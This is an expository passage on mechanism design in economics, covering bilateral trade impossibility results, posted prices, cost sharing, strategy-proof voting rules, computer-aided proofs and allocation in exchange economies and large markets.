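The planner can't create a small domain by offering people only a few answers. Suppose Ann and Bob may value the piano at anything from $0 to $400, but the planner accepts only reports of $100, $200 or $300 and uses the same rule. Each of them should claim $300 if their value is above $200 and $100 if it is below. The planner then learns only whether each would pay $200, and often has to break a tie without knowing who values the piano more.

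Such a rule can still do fairly well. If all values in this range are equally likely and a coin breaks ties, the piano is worth $250 on average to the person who gets it. Always giving it to whoever values it more would raise this average to about $267, while a coin toss alone would give $200. A second-price auction always gives the piano to the person who values it more, but if the winner's payment leaves the group, Ann and Bob together keep only about $133 of the value.

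Two clusters of values are easier to handle than three exact values. Suppose the piano is worth between $90 and $110 to anyone who doesn't play and between $290 and $310 to anyone who does. With $g$ at $200, nobody gains by lying about whether they play, even though each cluster contains infinitely many values. The planner may still choose the wrong person when two people are in the same cluster, but the mistake never costs more than $20.

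## What changes when either side may refuse?

Suppose Ann alone owns the piano and Bob wants to buy it. The planner chooses between a sale and no sale, and whatever Bob pays goes to Ann. When they inherited the piano together, one of them had to end up with it. Now either can refuse the sale, in which case Ann keeps the piano and Bob keeps his money. The rule must therefore satisfy participation at every profile.

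Ann's cost of selling the piano is what it is worth to her. Suppose her cost is 0 or 6 and Bob's value is 4 or 10, in hundreds of dollars. We write each profile with the cost first, so at (0, 10) Ann's cost is 0 and Bob's value is 10. Their total gain from a sale is Bob's value minus Ann's cost, which is 4 at (0, 4), 10 at (0, 10) and 4 at (6, 10). At (6, 4) Ann should keep the piano. Under an efficient rule, the gains therefore add up to 18 over the four profiles.

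No money can change hands without a sale, since whoever paid would have done better to stay out. That leaves three prices to set, and four inequalities rule out every choice, as in Manea and Maskin's example:

| Inequality | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| $p(0,4) \le 4$ | With value 4, Bob refuses to buy when Ann's cost is 0 |
| $p(0,10) \le p(0,4)$ | With value 10, Bob claims 4 when Ann's cost is 0 |
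| $p(6,10) \ge 6$ | With cost 6, Ann refuses to sell when Bob's value is 10 |
| $p(0,10) \ge p(6,10)$ | With cost 0, Ann claims 6 when Bob's value is 10 |

Bob's two inequalities require the price at (0, 10) to be at most 4, and Ann's two require it to be at least 6, so no price satisfies all four. The conflict also appears in their gains. At (0, 10), Bob could gain at least 6 by claiming a value of 4, and Ann could gain at least 6 by claiming a cost of 6. A strategy-proof rule must therefore give each of them at least 6 for reporting truthfully, a total of at least 12, but the sale produces a gain of only 10.

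If neither could refuse, the planner would succeed. Suppose either can insist on a sale at a price of 5. Ann insists if her cost is 0 and Bob insists if his value is 10, so a sale happens at every profile except (6, 4). Neither has a reason to lie, because each insists exactly when a price of 5 is good for them. But at (0, 4) Bob pays 5 for a piano worth 4 to him, and at (6, 10) Ann gets 5 for a piano worth 6 to her. With a right to refuse, both have to agree to the price.

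At a price of 4, the buyer and seller trade at (0, 4) and (0, 10) and gain 14 of the 18 units. At a price of 6, they trade at (0, 10) and (6, 10) and also gain 14. At a price of 5, they trade only at (0, 10) and gain 10. No deterministic strategy-proof rule can gain more than 14, because the four inequalities prevent sales at both (0, 4) and (6, 10).

### Which costs and values allow an efficient rule?

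The contradiction needs only two profiles where a sale is efficient, with Bob's value at one below Ann's cost at the other. Here, Bob's value is 4 at (0, 4) and Ann's cost is 6 at (6, 10). Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, show that the planner can't avoid the contradiction by charging Bob more than Ann receives and discarding the difference. At (0, 10), Bob would still pay at most 4 and Ann would need at least 6, so the planner would have to add money.

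An efficient strategy-proof rule therefore exists only if, across all the cases where a sale is efficient, the highest cost is no more than the lowest value. Any price between the two then works. That is why a price of 2 worked in the example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, where the cost is 1 or 4, the value is 0 or 3, and a sale is efficient only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3.

If Ann's cost and Bob's value come from the same list of numbers and either may refuse to trade, a strategy-proof and efficient rule is possible with three numbers but not with four. With 1, 2 and 3, a price of 2 suits every efficient sale. If 4 is added, no single price works, because a sale when Ann's cost is 1 and Bob's value is 2 needs a price of at most 2, and a sale when her cost is 3 and his value is 4 needs a price of at least 3. The limit was also three numbers when Ann and Bob inherited the piano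 together.

### Posted prices

Under a posted-price rule, the planner sets a price before hearing any reports, and a sale takes place only if both sides accept it. Hagerty and Rogerson showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (1987) that these are essentially the only trading rules under which both traders have a dominant strategy.

The proof is short for rules without chance. Suppose the planner arranges a sale at some profile. If we raise Bob's value to the highest possible one, there must still be a sale at the same price, or he would gain by lying at one of the two values. If we then lower Ann's cost to the lowest possible one, the sale and its price must again stay the same, or she would gain by lying at one of the two costs. Every sale therefore has the same price $p$ as the sale at the lowest cost and highest value. When Ann's cost is the lowest, Bob must be able to buy whenever his value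 is above $p$, or he would claim the highest value. Ann must then be able to sell to him whenever her cost is below $p$, or she would claim the lowest cost. So they trade whenever both strictly gain at $p$, and never when either would lose.

Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021) prove in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* that when a buyer and a seller bargain over the quantities of several goods, a deterministic rule is strategy-proof, voluntary and budget-balanced if and only if it posts prices.

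In an example economists often use, Ann's cost and Bob's value are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best posted price is ½. Both accept it in a quarter of cases, and when they do, Bob's value averages ¾ and Ann's cost ¼. The average gain is therefore ¼ × ½ = 1/8. Trading whenever the value exceeds the cost would gain 1/6 on average, so the best posted price achieves three quarters of the possible gain.

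A planner may also draw the price at random, as long as the reports don't affect the draw. When costs and values can be anything in an interval, there are no other balanced strategy-proof rules. Randomizing therefore can't improve on the best fixed price, because at least one price in the draw does at least as well as the draw.

Chance does help when there are gaps between the possible values. Take costs of 0 or 6 and values of 4 or 10, with a rule under which Ann sells for 4 whenever her cost is 0. If her cost is 6 and Bob's value is 10, they trade at 6 with probability ⅔. Otherwise they don't trade. When Ann's cost is 0 and Bob's value is 10, she gets 4 by being honest. If she claimed a cost of 6, she would get 6 with probability ⅔, which is also 4 on average. Neither of them can gain by lying in any other case. The total gains from trade over the four combinations of cost and value are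 4 + 10 + ⅔ × 4 = 16⅔, compared with 14 for the best posted price.

No strategy-proof rule does better in this example. Let $x$ and $y$ be the chances of a sale at (0, 4) and (6, 10). At (0, 10), Bob could gain at least $6x$ by claiming 4, and Ann could gain at least $6y$ by claiming 6. A strategy-proof rule must give them at least this much when they tell the truth. Their total gain is at most 10, so $6x + 6y \le 10$, and $x + y$ is at most 5/3. *Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* (2018) likewise finds that posted prices are not the only strategy-proof and voluntary rules when types are discrete, and that requiring posted prices can lead to a worse result.

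### When honesty only has to be best on average

Under the Bayesian standard, the planner can achieve efficient trade in this example. Suppose all four profiles are equally likely, and the planner sets the price at 4 for (0, 4), 5 for (0, 10) and 6 for (6, 10). If Bob's value is 10 and he is honest, he gains 5 or 4, depending on Ann's cost, an average of 4½. If he claims 4, he gains 6 when Ann's cost is 0 and nothing when it is 6, an average of 3. The calculation for Ann is the same when her cost is 0. Ann and Bob trade at all three profiles where trade is efficient, the payments balance, and nobody loses at any profile.

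The rule isn't strategy-proof, because if Bob knew that Ann's cost was 0, he would claim 4 and pay 4 instead of 5. But honesty is best for him as long as he thinks the probability that her cost is 0 is at most ⅘, and similarly for Ann.

To see when this is possible in general, we can compare the average gain from trade with the traders' average information rents. A trader's information rent is the gain they must receive for not imitating a less eager type. Bob must expect to gain at least 3 when his value is 10, because he could get that by claiming 4. His value is 10 half the time, so his rent averages 1½, as does Ann's. The average gain from trade is 18/4 = 4½, which is more than the total average rent of 3.

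Suppose Ann's cost is 0 or 9 and Bob's value is 1 or 10, with all four combinations equally likely. Efficient trade yields gains of 1, 10 and 1 in three cases and nothing in the fourth, for an average of 3. Bob could gain 9 half the time by claiming a value of 1, so he must expect to gain at least 4½ when his value is 10. His gain therefore averages at least 2¼ across his two values, and so does Ann's. Together they need at least 4½, which is more than the average gain of 3, so efficient trade is impossible even under the weaker standard.

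Matsuo (1989), in *On incentive compatible, individually rational, and ex post efficient mechanisms*, studied when these requirements are compatible. With two types on each side, the answer is a single inequality. Let Ann's cost be $c_L$ with probability $q$ and otherwise $c_H$, and let Bob's value be $v_H$ with probability $r$ and otherwise $v_L$, where $c_L < v_L < c_H < v_H$. An efficient rule exists exactly when

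$$q(1-r)(v_L - c_L) + (1-q)\,r\,(v_H - c_H) \ \ge\ q\,r\,(c_H - v_L).$$

At the profile with the low cost and the high value, the rents exceed the gain by $c_H - v_L$. The right side is the average of this shortfall, and the left side is the average gain from the two smaller trades, which can cover it. In the first example, the shortfall is 2 and the smaller trades yield 4 each. In the second, the shortfall is 8 and they yield 1 each. A strategy-proof rule can't move gains from one profile to another, so even a small shortfall prevents efficient trade.

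Whether efficient trade is possible therefore depends on the probabilities as well as the values. If the low cost and the high value both have probability $q$, efficient trade is possible in the first example when $q$ is at most ⅘, and in the second when $q$ is at most ⅕. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2016), in *Implementable and ex-post IR rules in bilateral trading with discrete values*, prove that for any finite sets of valuations, some choice of probabilities, all positive, allows efficient trade.

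*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for more types. A trading rule can be honest on average, voluntary and balanced if and only if a higher value never lowers Bob's average chance of buying, a higher cost never raises Ann's average chance of selling, and the average gain is at least as large as the average rents.

If Ann and Bob share a list of equally spaced and equally likely values, efficiency is possible with up to five values. With the values 0 to 4, the gains and the rents each sum to 20 over all 25 profiles. With the values 0 to 5, the gains sum to 35 and the rents to 40, so the gains no longer cover the rents. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen (2013), in *The bilateral trade model in a discrete setting*, also found that efficiency is possible only with a small number of valuations, and that the maximum depends on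 the probabilities.

When the gain doesn't cover the rents, the planner has to give up some trade. With costs of 0 or 9 and values of 1 or 10, the planner does best by making each of the two small trades with probability ⅝. The table shows the total gain over the four profiles in both examples.

| | Costs 0 or 6, values 4 or 10 | Costs 0 or 9, values 1 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner knows the cost and the value | 18 | 12 |
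| Best rule under the Bayesian standard | 18 | 11¼ |
| Best strategy-proof rule with chance | 16⅔ | 11⅑ |
| Best posted price | 14 | 11 |

In the second example, efficient trade is impossible under either standard, but a posted price keeps 92 per cent of the gain because the trades it misses would add little. In the first example, a posted price keeps only 78 per cent.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

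Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, under the Bayesian standard, if there are no gaps between the possible values, no rule can be honest on average, balanced and efficient while giving each trader, whatever their own type, an average gain of at least zero. They assume that Ann's cost and Bob's value are independent, that each has a continuous probability density that is positive throughout an interval, and that the two intervals overlap in more than a point. They also assume that both traders know these distributions and care about their average gain.

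The theorem is strong because its requirements are weak. Bob may lose at some profiles, as long as he doesn't expect to lose once he knows his own value. By the revelation principle, the theorem also covers every form of haggling. Without the participation requirement, the expected-effect payments that worked for the patio would give efficient trade, but some types would expect to lose.

To see why the theorem holds, let $F(t)$ be the probability that Ann's cost is below $t$, and $G(t)$ the probability that Bob's value is. Under an efficient rule, Bob buys with probability $F(t)$ when his value is $t$. If his value rises slightly, he can still make his old report and enjoy the piano a little more, so his average gain must rise at the rate $F(t)$. If his lowest possible value is $a_2$, his rent at value $v$ is therefore the integral of $F(t)$ from $a_2$ to $v$. Averaging over all his values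 up to the highest, $b_2$, gives

$$\int_{a_2}^{b_2} F(t)\,(1-G(t))\,dt.$$

If Ann's costs run from $a_1$ to $b_1$, the same argument gives her the same integral from $a_1$ to $b_1$.

The total gain is an integral of the same function. When Bob's value exceeds Ann's cost, the gain is the length of the interval between them, and a number $t$ lies in this interval with probability $F(t)(1-G(t))$. The average gain is therefore the integral over the whole range from $a_1$ to $b_2$. The two rents together cover this range once, and they cover the part where the two intervals overlap a second time. So the rents exceed the gain by

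$$\int_{a_2}^{b_1} F(t)\,(1-G(t))\,dt,$$

which is positive. This is also the smallest outside subsidy that would make efficient trade possible.

In the example with two types on each side, Bob got no rent when his value was 4, so part of the gain from the small trades was left over to cover the shortfall. When values are continuous, almost every type that trades can imitate a slightly less eager one, and the rents add up to more than the whole gain.

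The loss can be small even when the theorem applies. In the example with costs of 1 or 4 and values of 0 or 3, Myerson and Satterthwaite note that efficient trade becomes impossible if there is any positive density over the whole of both intervals. But if the density between the original values is tiny, a price of 2 still achieves almost all the gain from trade.

When cost and value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, trading whenever value exceeds cost gains 1/6 on average. Each trader's rent is also 1/6, so the planner would have to pay out twice the gain. The gains cover the rents only if they average at least ½ per trade. If Ann and Bob trade whenever the value exceeds the cost by at least $d$, the average gain per trade is $(1+2d)/3$, which reaches ½ when $d = ¼$. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that this is the best rule. Under it, trade happens in 9/32 of cases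 and the average gain is 9/64, or 27/32 of the full 1/6. A posted price of ½ also gains ½ per trade, but trade happens in only 8/32 of cases.

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple bargaining game that achieves the best result. Ann and Bob each name a price at the same time, and if Bob's is higher, they trade at the average. Suppose Ann's cost and Bob's value can each be anywhere from 0 to 120 dollars. In equilibrium, Ann asks for two thirds of her cost plus 30, and Bob offers two thirds of his value plus 10. If her cost is 60 and his value is 84, she asks for 70 and he offers 66. They don't trade, and miss a gain of 24 dollars, because each was bargaining for a better price.

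A broker who controls the trade and keeps any difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives would restrict trade further. In the example with values between 0 and 1, the broker earns most by allowing a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least ½.

### How much can the traders lose?

The share of the possible gain that the traders can keep depends on the distributions of cost and value. Liu and colleagues found the worst case under the Bayesian standard in 2026. If cost and value are independent, the best rule always achieves at least half of the possible gain, and for some distributions it achieves barely more than half. Earlier work had shown only that the guaranteed share was between 0.317 and 0.736.

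Strategy-proof rules have no such guarantee. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2026) notes that even the best fixed price can keep an arbitrarily small share of the gain. A fixed price leads to a sale only if it is above the seller's cost and below the buyer's value. If most of the gain comes from many small trades at different price levels, with values just above costs, any single price misses nearly all of it. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, a suitable fixed price loses at most half of the gain.

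The best fixed price does better if we count the value of the piano to whoever ends up with it, instead of the gain from trading it. By this measure, it always achieves about 74 per cent of the maximum. But a rule can also score well by this measure without allowing any trade. If Ann's cost is 100 and Bob's value is 110, a rule that never allows a sale achieves 91 per cent of the maximum and none of the gain from trade.

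A trading rule throws money away when it collects more from the buyer than it pays the seller. This never helps under the Bayesian standard, or when a strategy-proof rule does not use chance. But *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) gives a strategy-proof rule that uses chance and, by sometimes throwing money away, gains more on average than any posted price. Babaioff and colleagues show that this advantage can be arbitrarily large, even when cost and value are independent and the lost money counts against the rule.

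Their rules work like the lottery that gained 16⅔. A rule can include two trades that no single price would allow together, as long as neither is certain to happen. When a buyer with a higher value meets a seller with a lower cost, the buyer pays extra for a higher chance of trade, and that extra payment covers the rents. When every value is possible, the payments that keep both traders honest don't match at every profile, and the planner has to destroy the difference. Babaioff and colleagues prove that even these rules can't guarantee any fixed share of the possible gain.

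The planner can also relax strategy-proofness for one side only. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) describes a rule in which the planner sets a maximum price, the seller may lower it, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Bob then has a dominant strategy, and Ann only has to think about what the piano might be worth to him. She also has to guess what he thinks about her in the bargaining game with two simultaneous offers.

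Suppose the maximum price is 6 in the example with costs of 0 or 6 and values of 4 or 10. If Ann's cost is 6, she leaves the price there and sells only if Bob's value is 10. If her cost is 0, she can sell at 6 half the time or at 4 for certain, so she lowers the price to 4. All three efficient sales take place. This result depends on her beliefs, since with a cost of 0 she would keep the price at 6 if she thought Bob's value was 10 with probability above ⅔.

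### Sharing the cost of a project

Two people who share the cost of a project face the same problem as a buyer and a seller. Suppose a patio costs 10 and is worth either 4 or 10 to Ann and to Bob. If Ann's value is 10, she is willing to pay for the whole patio. If it is 4, she needs Bob to pay at least 6. So she is like a seller whose cost is 0 or 6, and Bob's contribution is the price. Building the patio is efficient unless both values are 4, and the gains in the other three cases are again 4, 10 and 4.

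The planner's options are also the same. With two agents, a strategy-proof, voluntary and balanced rule that does not use chance must fix each person's share of the cost in advance and build only if both agree to pay. If Ann's share is 6 and Bob's is 4, the planner builds whenever Ann's value is 10 and gains 14 of the possible 18. In *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*, Kuzmics and Steg (2016) treat projects and sales together and ask what happens with more people.

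With three or more people, other rules become possible. In a version of Kuzmics and Steg's example, a project costs 8 and is worth between 2 and 4 to each of Ann, Bob and Cat. The planner builds it if Ann's and Bob's reported values add up to at least 7. Ann then pays 7 minus Bob's reported value, Bob pays 7 minus Ann's, and Cat pays the rest. Ann and Bob can change their own payments only by stopping the project, and each wants to stop it exactly when the payment is more than the project is worth to them. Cat has no say, but she never loses, because she never pays more than 2, the least the project can be worth to her. The payments vary with the reports but always add up to 8.

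With two people, nobody is left to absorb the difference when one person's payment changes, so neither payment can depend on the reports.

The additional rules don't help a planner who wants the highest total value. In the example, fixed shares of 3 for Ann, 3 for Bob and 2 for Cat do better. With these shares, the planner builds whenever the other rule would, because Ann's and Bob's values can only add up to 7 if each is at least 3. The planner also builds when both values are 3.2. The other rule wouldn't build then, even though the total value is at least 8.4. Kuzmics and Steg prove that, whatever the distribution of values, some rule with fixed shares gives at least as high an average total as any other strategy-proof, voluntary and balanced rule that doesn't use chance.

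Fixed shares can also be negative, if some people need compensation. When Ann and Bob each valued a patio at −2, 1 or 4, the best strategy-proof rule that didn't use chance let either of them insist on building it, with Ann paying Bob 1, and gained 23 of a possible 24. If both must agree, the planner can still choose a fixed payment between them, but the best total falls to 20. Someone who values the patio at −2 will agree only if the other pays them at least 2, and a payer who values it at 1 would refuse to pay that much.

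Kuzmics and Steg also found that a single profile can force fixed shares. If there is any profile where the project goes ahead and each person could have stopped it by reporting their lowest value, the planner must build whenever everyone's value is above their fixed share, and must not build when anyone's is below it. Under any other strategy-proof, voluntary and balanced rule, whenever the project goes ahead, at least one person could not have stopped it by doing this, as with Cat.

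## Do more people or more outcomes remove the conflict?

Adding people or outcomes usually doesn't remove the conflict if everyone has to live with the same outcome. When each person receives something of their own, larger groups allow new rules, and in a large market one person may have almost nothing to gain by lying about their preferences.

### Merging people into blocs

Suppose there is an efficient strategy-proof rule for a hundred people choosing among three restaurants. Ann and Bob could use it by filling in fifty ballots each. The resulting two-person rule is efficient, because if both prefer Thai to Indian, so do all hundred ballots, and the planner doesn't book Indian. It is also strategy-proof. Suppose Ann's true ranking is TIF and she puts a different one on all fifty ballots. We can change her ballots from TIF to the false ranking one at a time. Under the original rule, each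 change is a lie by one person whose true ranking is TIF, so it never leads to a restaurant that TIF ranks higher, and neither do all fifty together.

An impossibility for two people therefore holds for every larger group, provided that the requirements still hold after people are merged into blocs. The absence of a dictator may not carry over. When three people vote by majority between two colours, nobody is a dictator, but if two of them form a bloc, that bloc is. With three restaurants, the two-person theorem implies only that for each split of a group into two blocs, one of them, the winning bloc, always gets its favourite as long as everyone within each bloc reports the same ranking. To find a dictator, we still have to show that a single person can be a winning bloc, and that she also gets her way when the others disagree among themselves.

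Suppose the smallest winning bloc has at least two members. Let X and Y be two parts that make up this bloc, and let Z be everybody else. Neither X nor Y wins alone, so Y and Z win together, and so do X and Z. X and Y also win together, since they make up the winning bloc. Let X report TIF, Y report IFT and Z report FTI.

| The planner books | Who can gain | How |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | Y | copies Z's ranking, and together they get French |
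| Indian | Z | copies X's ranking, and together they get Thai |
| French | X | copies Y's ranking, and together they get Indian |

Whatever the planner books, one bloc gains by lying. If its members change their reports one at a time, at least one change must help the person who makes it. So the smallest winning bloc is one person, say Ann.

Suppose that Ann's favourite is Thai but the planner books Indian when the others disagree. If the others switch to IFT one after another, Indian keeps winning, since otherwise someone whose true ranking is IFT could get Indian by giving their old report. But once the others all report the same ranking, Ann should get Thai, which is a contradiction. Ann is therefore a dictator.

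Adding a fourth restaurant doesn't remove the conflict. If Ann and Bob both rank Greek last, an efficient rule never books it, so they are choosing among the other three and one of them dictates. The same is true whichever restaurant they both rank last, and the dictator is the same person in every case. To see why, suppose Ann dictated when both rank Greek last, and Bob when both rank French last. Let Ann rank Thai first and Indian second, and let Bob rank Indian first and Thai second. Thai would win if both ranked Greek last, and Indian would win if both ranked French last. Ann and Bob can move from the first case to the second by swapping French and Greek in their rankings, one person at a time. Only Thai and Indian are efficient throughout, so one person's swap must change the winner from Thai to Indian. That person would gain either by making the swap or by reversing it, so the rule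 isn't strategy-proof. A similar switching argument covers the remaining profiles, where Ann and Bob rank different restaurants last.

This step relies on every ranking being possible. Chatterjee and Sen note that when the planner can rule out some rankings, reducing the problem to two people still works, but reducing it to three outcomes doesn't. The small case can then have good rules that the larger case lacks.

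### Leaving the small case to a computer

Computer proofs in this field work the same way. A researcher picks a small case, writes every requirement as a logical formula and uses a solver to show that no rule satisfies them all, as Endriss did for two people and three restaurants. The researcher then extends the result to larger cases by hand. Tang and Lin pioneered the method in 2009 with Arrow's theorem. There are 6³⁶ ways to turn two people's rankings of three outcomes into a group ranking, and they found that only 94 rank any two outcomes solely by how the people rank those two. Chatterjee and Sen believe that nobody could have conjectured this without a computer.

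*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) uses the method to study planners who choose a whole ranking instead of a single winner. For example, friends who want to try every restaurant in town need to agree on an order, which seems to leave more room for compromise than a single booking. Lederer assumes that each person wants the result to disagree with their own ranking on as few pairs of restaurants as possible. If Ann's ranking is TIF, she prefers ITF, which reverses one pair, to FTI, which reverses two.

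The planner wants a strategy-proof rule that treats everybody alike and puts Thai ahead of Indian whenever everybody does. With up to three restaurants, the Kemeny rule does this, given a suitable way of breaking ties. It chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with people's reported rankings, counted pair by pair. With four restaurants, it is not strategy-proof. Suppose five people report TIFG, FGTI, GITF, IFGT and TGFI, where G stands for Greek. The rule chooses GTIF, which has 13 disagreements, four of them with the fourth person. If that person reports FIGT instead, the rule chooses FGTI, which disagrees with their true ranking on only three pairs.

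Lederer proves that no rule meets the requirements if there are at least five outcomes and an even number of people, or four outcomes and a number of people divisible by four. The computer handled the base cases of two people with five outcomes and four people with four outcomes.

Two people can rank five restaurants in 120² = 14,400 ways, and for each of these profiles the planner can choose any of 120 rankings. Treating the two people alike reduces the number of profiles to 7,260. The formula also omits any result that reverses the order of two restaurants when both people agree on it, which leaves 227,880 yes-or-no statements and 59,445,060 conditions on them. The solver took less than a minute to show that the conditions contradict each other.

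The bloc argument extends the result to larger groups. If there were a rule for eight people, four people could use it by filling in two ballots each. Everyone must fill in the same number of ballots, because otherwise the new rule might not treat them alike, so the theorem covers only multiples of the base cases. Extra restaurants go at the bottom of every ballot, as in the lottery theorem of Brandl and colleagues, and an ex post efficient rule can't choose them.

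But with four outcomes and an odd number of people, either three or five, the solver found rules that meet all the requirements. With five or more outcomes, Lederer can extend the impossibility to odd groups only by also requiring the planner to put Thai ahead of Indian even when one person disagrees. If we fix one person's ballot in such a rule, we get a rule for the remaining even group, which the theorem excludes.

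Like Endriss, Lederer looked for a small set of conditions that contradict each other. In similar proofs, such a set often involves fewer than 20 profiles. For two people and five outcomes, the smallest set Lederer found involves about 200 profiles. The written proof takes more than 20 pages and uses strategy-proofness over 3,000 times. For four people and four outcomes, the set involves thousands of profiles, and there is no readable proof. Isabelle, the program that also checked the lottery theorem, verified both base cases and the step from them to larger cases.

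The theorem allows strategy-proof rules that have no dictator and respect unanimous comparisons, but these rules favour some people over others. The result also depends on how people compare rankings. If a lie counts as manipulation only when it produces a ranking between the liar's true ranking and the honest result, the Kemeny rule is strategy-proof for any number of outcomes.

More outcomes can make lying more profitable. Suppose a person's payoff is the number of pairs of outcomes on which the result agrees with their ranking. With ten outcomes, a lie under the Kemeny rule can multiply the payoff by 35 or more. Lederer also studied a rule that orders the outcomes by the worst rank anyone gives them. Under this rule, a lie can multiply the payoff by at most $m-2$ with $m \ge 4$ outcomes, or 8 with ten. No rule in a broad class of scoring rules has a smaller maximum.

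### A conflict that starts at twelve voters

A conflict can also be absent from small cases and appear only in larger ones. Suppose the planner wants an option to win whenever it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and also wants nobody to be worse off by voting than by staying home. Moulin proved that with four or more options and at least 25 voters, no rule meets both requirements. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found that the conflict starts at exactly 12 voters, and used a solver to find a rule that meets both requirements for four options and up to 11 voters.

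With four options and seven voters, the obvious formula would have had more than 400 billion statements. Brandt and colleagues first considered only rules based on the majority margin between each pair of options, which kept the problem manageable up to about 16 voters. They then used the resulting proofs to guide the search for a proof that covers all rules.

### Two people dividing goods

The bloc argument requires everyone in a bloc to want the same result. They do when choosing a shared restaurant, but not when each person receives their own payment or goods. Ann's lie may then help Cat without helping Ann, so the two would gain as a bloc even though neither has a reason to lie alone. This is why the number of values needed for the piano impossibility could rise with the number of heirs.

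Suppose Ann and Bob each own six bottles of wine and six kilos of cheese. Ann's utility from $w$ bottles and $c$ kilos is $w^{2/3}c^{1/3}$, so she always spends two thirds of her budget on wine. Bob spends one third of his on wine. Trading at the price where supply equals demand is efficient. If both are honest, a bottle costs as much as a kilo, and Ann ends up with 8 bottles and 4 kilos. If she claims to spend only 5/9 of her budget on wine, the price of a bottle falls to 0.8 kilos, and she gets 7.5 bottles and 4.8 kilos. To her, this is as good as about 1.8 per cent more of both goods than she gets by being honest.

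Hurwicz proved in 1972 that with two people and two goods, no efficient strategy-proof rule always leaves both people at least as well off as they started. *Strategy-Proofness versus Efficiency in Exchange Economies* (Ju 2001) reviews later results. Dasgupta and colleagues showed that even without this requirement, every efficient strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, but their proof relied on preferences that change abruptly. Zhou proved the same for ordinary continuous preferences in 1991, and Schummer proved it for much smaller sets of preferences, including linear ones. Ju extended the result to several kinds of smooth preferences.

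Two people are easier to analyse than three because Bob gets whatever Ann doesn't. A result in Momi (2011), *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with many agents*, implies that Ann's report can't change Bob's utility. At an efficient division, both would swap wine for cheese at the same rate, so a small change that hurts Bob helps Ann. If a slightly different report by Ann hurt Bob, she would gain by making it, and if it helped him, she would gain by sticking to her original report when the different one was true.

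Dictatorship follows quickly if doubling the amounts in two bundles never changes how a person compares them. When both people have the same tastes $R$, an efficient rule gives Ann some share $s(R)$ of everything and Bob the rest. Neither person's report can change the other's utility. So if Ann's tastes are $R$ and Bob's are $R'$, Ann must like her bundle exactly as much as the share $s(R)$ of everything, and Bob must like his exactly as much as the share $1-s(R')$.

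If $s(R)$ is at most $s(R')$, we could give Ann any share between the two and Bob the rest, and both would do at least as well. But people with different tastes can improve on such a division by trading, unless one of them has nothing. So the rule is inefficient unless both shares are 0 or both are 1. If $s(R)$ is larger than $s(R')$, the same argument works with Ann's and Bob's tastes swapped. In both cases, one person always gets everything.

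The conflict disappears on some special domains. Suppose Ann and Bob dislike risk and share a harvest that will be the same size whatever the weather. If they agree on the odds of each kind of weather, giving each half in every case is always efficient, as Ju notes, so the planner doesn't have to ask them anything.

### More people dividing goods

With a third person, there are efficient strategy-proof rules without a dictator. Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein described one in 1981, in which Cat never gets anything but her reported tastes determine whether Ann or Bob gets all the goods. Nobody can gain by lying, because Cat gets nothing whatever she reports, and Ann and Bob have no influence. The result is efficient because any change would take something from the person who has everything. Momi proved that with three people, every efficient strategy-proof rule is either of this type or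 dictatorial.

Zhou had conjectured that in larger groups, too, somebody would always be left with nothing. Kato and Ohseto disproved this in 2002 with a rule for four or more people under which anybody may receive the goods. To see how this is possible, suppose the planner asks Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan whether they would rather have all the wine than all the cheese, and gives everything to one of them:

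- Ann, if Bob says no and Cat says yes.
- Bob, if Cat says no and Ann says yes.
- Cat, if Ann says no and Bob says yes.
- Dan, if Ann, Bob and Cat all give the same answer.

Exactly one of these cases always applies, and nobody's own answer affects whether they get the goods. Without Dan, there would be nobody to give the goods to when the other three agree.

These rules have no dictator, but they are hardly more appealing than dictatorship, since one person still gets everything. Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, proved that this is unavoidable when there are at least as many goods as people. In an efficient division, prices determine the mix of goods each person wants. If these mixes differ enough, there is only one way to scale them to use up all the goods. One person's bundle then determines everybody else's, as it does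 with two people. The restriction on the number of goods has since proved unnecessary.

All these rules also let people decide who gets the goods without affecting their own share. If the planner forbids this, only dictatorships are left, whatever the size of the group. Serizawa proved in 2002 that no efficient strategy-proof rule exists if people start with goods of their own and must never end up worse off.

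### Large markets

The conflict remains in a larger market, but the gains from lying can shrink quickly. Suppose ten people like Ann and ten like Bob trade wine and cheese at the price that balances supply and demand. Ann's best lie gains her about 0.012 per cent instead of 1.8 per cent, because her demand hardly affects the price. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* credits Roberts and Postlewaite with the first major analysis of such incentives, in 1976, and three later works with proving that honesty becomes optimal in the limit.

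Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turned this idea into a general standard. Honesty has to be best only in the limit as the market grows, and only on average, when the others' reports are independent draws from one distribution that gives every report some probability. Both the limit and the averaging make this weaker than strategy-proofness, so in a finite market honesty may not be a dominant strategy for anyone.

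Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, therefore require the probability that honesty is a dominant strategy for everybody at once to approach 1 as the market grows. They designed a rule for assigning bundles such as course schedules without money. The planner gives people random budgets of tokens, rounds the overall distribution of reports to a point on a randomly placed grid, and calculates prices from the rounded distribution. One person's report rarely changes the rounding, and when it doesn't, everyone gets the best bundle they can afford at fixed prices. A coarser grid makes lying less useful but the result less efficient. With a suitable grid, the inefficiency also vanishes as the market grows, although the assignments may slightly exceed the number of places available.

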